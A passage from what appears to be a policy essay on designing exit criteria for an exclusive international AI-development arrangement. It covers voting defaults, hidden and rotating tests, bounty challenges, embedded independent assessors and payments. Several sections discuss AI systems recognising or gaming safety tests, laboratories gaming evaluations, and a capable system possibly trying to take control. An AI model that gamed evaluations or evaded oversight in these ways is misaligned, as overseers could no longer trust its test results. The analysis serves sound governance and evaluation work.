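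France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before it expired. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions off received four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Under the usual rule, the three governments would have needed a new resolution to restore them, which Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed. The default therefore changed the result. The approaching expiry date also gave the three governments a reason to act.

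The snapback had limits. Russia and China, two of the states best placed to undermine the sanctions, joined Iran in calling its use unlawful, so the sanctions returned formally but without their support. When the United States tried to trigger the same clause in 2020, most Council members refused to recognise the attempt because the country had left the deal two years earlier. Renewed sanctions also could not erase what Iran had learned from enriching uranium in the meantime.

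### Nauru's two-year deadline

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed outside national jurisdiction, has a rule for breaking deadlocks. Its council adopts mining regulations by consensus, so a few states could delay them indefinitely. Under a 1994 agreement, a member whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the council to finish the regulations within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application.

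Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, invoked the rule in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any regulations. Members disagreed about whether they would have to approve an application or only consider it. The council declared that commercial mining should not begin without regulations and aimed to adopt them in 2025, but its July session that year also ended without them. In April 2025, the company had applied for a permit from the United States, which does not belong to the Authority and has its own law on seabed mining.

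Nauru forced the subject onto the agenda, and a small excluded state might value being able to do the same. But the other members could wait because they didn't accept that the deadline obliged them to allow mining. Excluded states that wanted a deadline for an AI monopoly would need to specify what happens when it passes, which MacAskill's draft does not do. The case also shows that a right to trigger a deadline might serve a company as much as a country, since an AI company that had lost its frontier work to the exclusive body could look for a small state willing to use that right on its behalf.

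### A pause as the default

The parties could choose a default that incumbents and excluded states both dislike. Suppose that if they had neither opened development nor renewed the monopoly by a set date, the exclusive body also had to stop its frontier work until they agreed. None of the four proposals includes this default, but the private-stakes model suggests why it might help. An incumbent that would lose 1.5 from opening would lose the same monopoly benefits in a pause, so its private stake would no longer affect its choice between the two. Like a neutral party, it would prefer opening whenever the risk was below 2%. So would an incumbent that would lose 3 and would otherwise never open. The excluded state would still accept opening at any risk below 3.5%, so if opening needed everyone's consent, it would happen whenever the risk was below 2%.

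However, a pause would interrupt shared work on medicines and safety research as well as monopoly income. If each party valued that work at 0.5, the incumbents would accept a 2.5% risk to avoid losing it, and premature opening would become more likely. Excluded states could also refuse a reasonable renewal to extract concessions. Incumbents would have to trust that a real pause would follow if talks failed, even though they controlled the exclusive body. Kill switches like those in MacAskill's proposal might make the pause enforceable, but only if the excluded states also had access to them.

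### Opening in stages

A mistaken vote would do less harm if the parties could open development in stages and reverse any stage that proved dangerous. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, favours a global pause that would end once it was clear how to make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe. The pause would resume before the risk rose above negligible, possibly soon after it ended.

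A right to reverse could persuade incumbents to open sooner. Suppose that assessors put the risk of a stage at 2.5% and expect a reversal to catch four out of five dangerous developments in time. That leaves a risk of 0.5%, the most the cautious incumbent would accept. If a reversal would actually catch only one in five, the remaining risk is 2%, four times that limit. An excluded state that wanted to open early would therefore have reason to exaggerate how easily opening could be reversed, and an incumbent that wanted to stay closed would have reason to claim that it couldn't be reversed at all.

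Both would be partly right, because the parties can cancel a permission but cannot make people forget a method or delete every copy of a file. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot prevent people from using models whose weights are already public, so their draft prohibits only large amounts of further training on them. If a published model were dangerous without further training, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

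Restoring an old training limit would not restore the old level of safety. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If open research continued at that pace for three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what once took 27 times as many. To make a limit of 10²⁴ as restrictive as it was originally, the parties would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²², which many more organisations could reach in secret.

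How much a reversal could achieve depends on what the parties have opened:

| Stage of opening | What a reversal could stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers run supervised experiments at the exclusive facility | Their access | What they have learned |
| Licensed laboratories train models on monitored chips | Further training, and use of the models on those chips | New methods and any stolen weights |
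| Any laboratory may train up to a higher limit | Large training runs, if inspectors can find the chips | New methods, experienced staff and hidden models |
| Laboratories publish their weights | Future publication | Every copy already made |

This is a reason to leave publication until last and to require more votes for it than for the other stages. MacAskill's list of major decisions does this in part, since releasing weights would need two thirds of the votes while raising the training limit apparently would not. But new methods can spread at every stage, so even in a careful sequence, each stage would make exclusivity somewhat harder to restore.

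Someone must also have the power to reverse a stage. If any one incumbent could do so, as any participant could restore the sanctions on Iran, laboratories in the excluded states would hesitate to invest billions in work that a competitor's government could stop. If a reversal needed consensus, a government could block it to protect a dangerous laboratory of its own. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers a compromise by letting the head of the technical body change the training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so the official could stop a dangerous project quickly but could not restore the monopoly permanently. However, the draft's voting rule would let either the United States or China end the closure after 30 days by refusing to approve it, even if the dangerous project was its own.

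## Designs that make exit criteria harder to game

Voting rules and defaults decide whose view prevails, but they don't stop any party from distorting the evidence before the vote. Other designs could make distortion harder or less rewarding. Nobody has used any of them to end an AI monopoly, so the case for them rests on simple models, experience in other fields and the agreements that AI companies made with outside assessors in 2026.

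### Fixing the criteria early or leaving them for later

A government that does not know whether it will be an incumbent or an excluded state has little reason to bias the exit criterion. In the private-stakes model, an incumbent loses 1.5 from opening and an excluded state gains 1.5, while a neutral party would open if the risk of catastrophe were below 2%. A state that thinks it equally likely to be either expects the gain and loss to cancel out, so it would also write a 2% limit into the treaty. A state that is 80% sure of becoming an incumbent expects to lose 0.9 from opening and would want a limit of 1.1%.

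This is a reason to fix the criteria before the exclusive body exists, but many governments could already guess which side they would be on. Finke estimates that American AI models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state, and Forethought's draft treaty names the nine founding members of its consortium. Early drafting would help more by preventing later manipulation. Once the criteria are in the treaty, it would be hard for incumbents to add a condition just as excluded states are about to meet the old ones, or for excluded states to ask for a lower threshold after failing.

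Both sides could still abuse the drafting. Excluded states could withhold their signatures until they got a lax criterion, and incumbents could insist on a strict one, knowing how hard it would be to change. Laboratories would then have years to prepare for a known test, and might learn to pass it without achieving what it was meant to measure, an example of Goodhart's law. In 1992, European governments agreed on the conditions for joining the euro, but they still read the debt rule generously when they first chose members six years later.

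Commenters on LessWrong argued about the opposite approach when discussing the MIRI draft. Supporters of a rival scheme, in which governments would keep scaling up AI for as long as they could control it, complained that the draft had no exit plan. A defender replied that the rival scheme had no better one. The treaty would create a body that could change the rules and judge safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) once researchers produced credible ones. The defender thought any more specific plan would be artificial and preferred to leave the decision to people who would know more. A critic answered that the draft would also slow practical safety research on existing kinds of AI. If so, the body might have few safety cases to judge.

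The defender is right that nobody can name the correct tests today, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). But trusting successors with the details assumes they will want to find the right answer. That assumption is more plausible under MIRI's general halt, where the leading states also wait, than under an exclusive arrangement, where the successors would include officials of the states that profit from the monopoly.

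Finke's option of setting the criteria later has a precedent in the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to study the ozone layer and left binding cuts in emissions to a later agreement. For AI, he would instead impose the restrictions at once and defer only the conditions for relaxing them. The drafters could then observe how the restrictions affected safety research, but by then every party would also know exactly what it stood to gain or lose.

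States could decide at the start how much risk to accept, who judges and what happens by default, since these are mainly questions of values and power. A technical body could write the tests later and revise them when it has new evidence. In the model, this division would prevent an open argument over whether the limit should be 0.5% or 2%, but it would not stop a state from influencing the tests that estimate the risk.

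### Hidden and changing tests

Assessors can make it harder to prepare for a test by keeping its contents secret and changing them each time. Suppose they have a pool of 1,000 situations in which an AI system might do something dangerous, and a laboratory has trained its system to behave well in 900 of them without making it safer in general. If the assessors draw 50 situations at random after the laboratory hands over the system, the chance that they draw none of the other 100 is below 1%. Allowing only one attempt would also stop a laboratory from testing many versions and reporting only the luckiest result.

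Volkswagen's diesel cars show why test conditions should vary. Their software detected when they were in the standard laboratory test and fully controlled nitrogen oxide emissions only then. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

AI systems can also recognise tests without being programmed to. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. New questions will not help much if the system can still tell it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that examining only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, including the one behind an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems during their development. Assessors would therefore also need unannounced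 access to training records and internal use.

If the test questions are secret, incumbents who choose the examiners could make the test harder whenever an excluded state's programme looked likely to pass, and outsiders could not compare the new test with the previous one. An excluded state could steal the questions or bribe someone to reveal them.

Some safeguards would limit both abuses. Assessors could publish a digital fingerprint of the test beforehand, which would reveal nothing about the questions but would later prove that nobody had changed them. They could run every new test on the same few reference systems, including one built by the exclusive body, to check that the test had not become harder or easier. And they could publish the questions afterwards, unless the questions themselves were dangerous. That would partly answer Cotra's worry that nobody can develop good safety standards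 by relying on opaque judgements.

### Requiring a pass on several measures

If a treaty names several measures and requires a pass on all of them, no party can mislead by picking one favourable test. Combinations work best when the usual shortcut improves the result on one measure and worsens it on another. In tests by Ren and colleagues, for instance, more capable models did better on truthfulness but worse on biosecurity, so a laboratory could not satisfy limits on both just by training a larger model.

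Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five independent tests, and that a safe programme has a 95% chance of passing each one and an unsafe programme has a 30% chance. An excluded state might game one test so that its unsafe programme always passes it. Incumbents might instead make one test so harsh that even a safe programme has only a 20% chance of passing it.

| Rule | Unsafe programme approved | Unsafe programme approved if it games one test | Safe programme approved | Safe programme approved if incumbents obstruct one test |
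|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a single test | 30% | 100% | 95% | 20% |
| Pass all five | 0.2% | 0.8% | 77% | 16% |
| Pass any four of five | 3% | 8% | 98% | 85% |

Requiring a programme to pass all five tests almost eliminates approvals of unsafe programmes, even when one games a test. But it lets incumbents block approval by obstructing any one of the five. They could also add more tests. A safe programme would pass all of 20 honest tests only 36% of the time.

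Letting a programme fail one of the five tests makes obstruction much less effective, but it lets through about ten times as many unsafe programmes that game a test. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it would be to end the exclusive arrangement too early. The parties could also refuse to allow the most dangerous failures, such as helping with a biological weapon.

Real tests are less independent than this. A programme that fooled an AI grader might pass several tests at once. Incumbents could also exploit conflicts between tests, like those Desai and colleagues found, by requiring high scores on two tests that no system can pass together. One protection is to accept a combination of pass marks only after some existing system has met it. If the exclusive body's own best system cannot meet it, the incumbents would have to explain why they consider that system safe enough to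 run.

### Paying people to disprove safety claims

A treaty could require an applicant to make a specific claim about its system, rather than prove that the system is safe, and offer a reward to anyone who shows the claim to be false. The applicant might claim, for example, that nobody can get its system to give working instructions for a nerve agent. The evidence would come from people who want to find a flaw, which would make selective reporting by the applicant much less useful.

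The jailbreak trial that Finke describes supports this design, because the public challenge succeeded after the paid testers had failed. Having more teams helps because attackers think of different things. If each team has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent teams will find it.

Excluded states might pay a successful attacker to keep quiet. If approval is worth 50 to them and the prize for finding a flaw is 5, they can afford to outbid the prize for one team. But if 20 teams had found the flaw, buying their silence would take more than 100. Incumbents would be more inclined to fund the attacks. This would help everyone as long as the flaws were real, but incumbents could also hold back a flaw and reveal it the day before the vote. Requiring attackers to report a flaw within, say, 30 days of finding it would make that riskier.

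The same method could test claims of danger. Suppose the incumbents say that no known safeguard can stop a thief from misusing a stolen model. A prize for a safeguard that survives attack would give outsiders a way to refute them, if the exclusive body gave them a suitable model to work on.

Challenges are a poor test of some risks. Attackers can search for a prompt that defeats a safeguard, but they cannot safely find out whether a very capable system would try to take control if it had the chance. A claim that survives is convincing only if attackers tried hard to break it, so the treaty would have to specify a minimum number of teams, their access to the system and the size of the prize. Otherwise an applicant could offer a prize too small to attract serious attackers.

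### Reasons for refusal

To prevent indefinite delay, a treaty could require any government that votes against opening to identify which part of the criterion is unmet, cite its evidence and state what further evidence would change its vote. If the applicant then supplied that evidence, there would be a presumption in favour of opening, and the government could raise a new objection only if something new had happened. An honest sceptic would lose little, but a government protecting a monopoly would have to commit to a condition that outsiders might meet.

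Many AI companies already publish conditions that a model must meet before release. Finke also encourages them to develop these into sufficient conditions that could serve in an international agreement. Excluded states would then know when refusal must stop, not just what will lead to it.

International trade law contains a similar duty. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety, a government may restrict imports provisionally when the science is uncertain, but it must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. A government can fail to justify a restriction and still keep it, as the European Union (EU) did with its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1998 WTO judges found that the ban was not based on a proper assessment of the risks, but the EU kept it and accepted American tariffs on $116.8 million of its exports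 a year.

Incumbents could technically comply by naming evidence that would take 30 years to collect. The presumption in favour of opening would then never apply, but outsiders could at least criticise the demand, because it would be public. The parties could also let a panel strike out any demand that no existing method could meet. If incumbents said that their reasons were secret, they could show those reasons to security-cleared inspectors from the excluded states.

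Excluded states could abuse the rule too. If an incumbent honestly answered "a two-year trial without a serious failure", the applicant could run the trial on a system that hardly anyone used. The incumbent should therefore be able to object that the evidence does not show what it asked for, and the panel would have to decide. For fairness, governments voting to open should also have to say what finding would make them reverse their vote.

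### Supervised research access

Supervised access would let researchers from excluded states propose experiments and run them at the exclusive facility. They could then check the incumbents' warnings and develop safety methods for the most advanced systems, and incumbents would find it harder to withhold reassuring results.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion expected that, even without a special rule, safety researchers under the MIRI draft could ask the international body for more computing power than the treaty allowed. The body would have independent experts confirm the need and then supply a data centre. Under an exclusive arrangement, researchers would need a firmer right to computing power, because incumbents that did not want reassuring results could reject applications for security reasons, approve them slowly or offer only last year's models. A treaty could reserve a fixed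 share of the facility's computing time for outside researchers and let a panel without an incumbent majority allocate it.

Excluded states could use the access to learn methods for a secret programme of their own. Running their tests for them, without letting their staff see the model, would reduce that risk. Hardware can help by producing a signed record of which software ran (attestation). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The extra computing cost was estimated at under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and reviewing code.

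Rival states would need more than the pilot provided. Some of Google's proprietary code remained in the system, so outsiders could not inspect everything that ran, and Google's own services signed and verified the record. A company and a willing partner can accept that, as they did here, but an excluded state would have little reason to trust a record signed by the incumbents. The incumbents and the excluded state would probably have to build the verification hardware together and each hold one of the keys that sign the result.

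### Terms for independent assessors

Many of these designs need someone to run tests, judge challenges or inspect records. The closest current examples of such access are the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside assessors in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

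METR's rights have grown quickly. Companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could not block the whole report, but any of them could withdraw without the public knowing. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto their review, although it removed nothing. Under the October terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions only within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

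OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic and suggests what rival states would need.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Change needed among rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
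| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests | The treaty guarantees access, and a neutral panel settles disputes quickly |
| Funding | No payment, but free use of models | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and provides equipment | A common fund that no single party can cut off |
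| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within preset categories | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | A panel decides, and cleared inspectors from both sides see the full report |
| Publication | METR publishes without a veto and can say whether redactions affected its findings | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models | Assessors must publish a conclusion about every system relevant to the exit decision |

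METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests these terms by examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

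Such disclosure is valuable because it shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgement. It would be much less satisfactory under an exclusive arrangement, because the redactions would be meant to prevent progress by the excluded states, which would also be deciding whether to keep obeying the ban. They would be unlikely to accept decisive evidence that only the incumbents and their chosen assessor could see.

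The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models would be even worse. The exclusive body might never release its most capable systems, and an assessor on these terms could then publish nothing about them. Transluce can at least give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can appeal to that committee about access. Among rival states, a committee like this would need members from both sides.

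Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to hide a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. An excluded state could learn something from such a refusal, much as it could from a reasoned vote against opening.

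Critics consider the access OpenAI gives assessors too limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks talking to employees shows assessors what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its choice of assessors may matter as much as their access. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. METR, by contrast, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within agreed limits.

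Access also does not make an assessor independent. A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to the industry (which METR had itself disclosed), and that Anthropic could take away its authority at any time. The later terms give METR more access but do not remove these objections. For the October assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

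An assessor that depends on a company for fees, computing or future access has a reason to avoid offending it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better. An assessor that depends on incumbent members could be pushed towards recommending that the monopoly continue.

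Control over staff would also need to change. Transluce can send only people whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. States have a similar right to reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in September 2023 Iran used it to bar several of the agency's most experienced experts on its nuclear programme. A treaty could let incumbents reject a fixed number of people but require them to accept a replacement from the same country for each one.

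The timing of publication could also affect an exit decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors made them public. Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but an excluded state's laboratory could use it to repair only the example the assessors had found, and an incumbent could use it to hold back a reassuring report until after a vote. All governments with a vote should therefore receive the findings at the same time, even if the public has to wait.

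### Penalties

A penalty deters gaming if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from gaming. Suppose gaming a test brings a programme 50, the value of passing in the earlier pass-mark example. The penalty must exceed 250 if assessors catch one cheat in five, but only 100 if they catch half.

This assumes that cheats keep their gains, which is realistic if assessors discover the gaming only after development has opened. If assessors caught it in time to cancel the approval, a cheat would gain 50 only when undetected. With a detection rate of one in five, a penalty above 200 would then deter cheating. Early detection also prevents the dangerous opening, a benefit that the difference in penalties does not measure.

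Very large penalties can deter honest parties too. If assessors wrongly accuse 4% of honest programmes, an honest programme loses an average of 10 under a penalty of 250, compared with 4 under a penalty of 100. Incumbents could increase that loss by making false accusations. Better detection is therefore preferable to larger penalties, as long as it does not produce many more false alarms.

Neither side could easily punish a great power for gaming the exit criteria. The European Union has kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite American tariffs, and a state defending an AI monopoly would have far more at stake. The parties could make penalties easier to enforce by collecting the money in advance. Each would deposit a bond with a neutral institution and lose it if assessors showed that it had falsified evidence or hidden results. Rich incumbents might still give up the bond to keep their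 monopoly for a few more years, unless the bond was worth more to them than those years.

Penalties for cheating should not distort the decision about when to end the monopoly. If incumbents lost the monopoly whenever someone caught them cheating, development might open while it was still dangerous, and excluded states would have a strong reason to frame them. If excluded states had to wait another ten years after an offence, incumbents would likewise have a strong reason to frame them. Losing money, or the right to choose assessors, would punish the offender without changing the standard of evidence for ending the monopoly.

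### Payments on opening

Besides penalizing cheating, a design can use payments to weaken the motive for it. In the private-stakes model, suppose the excluded state pays the incumbent 1.5 when development opens. The payment cancels the excluded state's private gain of 1.5 and the incumbent's private loss. Both would then open at any risk below 2%, like the neutral party, and neither would benefit from exaggerating or hiding danger.

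The amount has to be about right:

| Payment on opening | Incumbent opens below | Excluded state opens below | Both agree below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 1% | 1% |

An incumbent would have reason to overstate its loss to receive a larger payment. If it got 2.5, it would want to open too early, and the excluded state would become the cautious one. The payment also works perfectly only when the incumbent's private loss equals the excluded state's private gain. If the incumbent stood to lose 3 and the excluded state to gain 1.5, no transfer between them could bring both to 2%. The best payment would be 2.25, which would bring both to 1.25%.

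The treaty would set the payment in advance, and the excluded states would owe it whenever development opened, regardless of how each government had voted. These terms would distinguish the payment from buying a safety judgement, which would itself be manipulation. A sum negotiated just before the vote would be much harder to distinguish from a bribe.

States have previously paid another state to give up income from exclusive control. Denmark charged ships a toll to pass between the North Sea and the Baltic until 1857, when other maritime states bought it out for a one-time payment of about 33.5 million Danish rigsdaler. Britain and Russia, whose ships and trade used the route heavily, owed more than half. The case shows that states can agree on such a price and divide it among themselves. But nobody feared that free passage would cause a catastrophe, and the value of an AI monopoly would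 be much harder to estimate than Denmark's loss, which states could estimate from its toll receipts.

The payment arrangement would be credible only if it protected the money from both sides. Excluded states might refuse to pay once their laboratories had started work, and incumbents might take the money and then delay the licences. A neutral institution could collect the full sum before the vote and release part of it as each stage of opening took effect. If the parties later reversed a stage for safety reasons, part of the money would go back to the excluded states.

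Affordability is a bigger problem because the excluded states would owe the money as soon as the arrangement opened, years before their AI industries earned anything. They could pay from a levy on later AI revenue instead, but incumbents would then have to trust the excluded states' accounts. Small countries with little to gain from opening should pay little or nothing, so the bridge powers would have to pay most of the money while also funding their own training runs.

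Excluded states could fairly object to paying at all. They accepted the ban for the sake of safety, and the incumbents earned their extra income only because the ban kept competitors out. Paying to end a restriction that is no longer necessary would resemble paying a ransom. Incumbents who expect compensation might also build up monopoly income so that they could later claim a larger loss. A price fixed at the start would remove that incentive, but it might be badly wrong by the time development opened.

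### Sharing benefits during exclusivity

Incumbents could instead share the benefits of the monopoly while it lasted. In the model, this has the same effect on votes. If the incumbent gives the excluded state 1.5 for as long as exclusivity continues, the incumbent no longer loses from opening and the excluded state no longer gains, so both would again open below 2%. But here the states that profit from the ban pay those it excludes, and they can do so from the monopoly's income.

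Forethought's proposal includes a version of this. Countries outside the consortium that agree not to train frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access to its AI, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, half divided equally between countries and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, a country with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.08% of the project.

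That would change the incentives only slightly. Suppose the incumbents' loss of 1.5 consists entirely of monopoly profit and they give a tenth of it to the excluded state. The incumbents' limit would rise from 0.5% to 0.65%, and the excluded state's would fall from 3.5% to 3.35%. The two limits would meet only if the incumbents gave up all of their private advantage, which would remove one of their main reasons for joining.

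Continuing benefits are easier to enforce than a single payment in one respect, because the excluded states can threaten to stop obeying the ban if the incumbents stop sharing. The incumbents could make a similar threat, since Forethought's proposal shuts countries that lose their good standing out of AI-related trade. If incumbents could decide who was in good standing, they might punish a government for voting to end the exclusive arrangement. Benefits should therefore depend only on obeying the ban, and assessors rather than incumbents should judge whether a country has obeyed it.

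Excluded states could also receive so much that they prefer exclusivity. A state that received 2.5 during exclusivity would lose 1 from opening, and would want the arrangement to stay closed at any risk above 1%. A government whose budget depended on this income might keep voting for the monopoly even though its companies and citizens would benefit from competition.

Combining income sharing with a payment on opening might work better than either method alone. Sharing half of the 1.5 during exclusivity would move the two limits to 1.25% and 2.75%, and a payment of 0.75 on opening would then bring both to 2%. The incumbents would give up less income while the monopoly lasted, and the excluded states would owe half as much when it ended. But this works only for advantages that money can replace. Incumbents could share the income from a military AI system but not the advantage of being the only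 states that had one.
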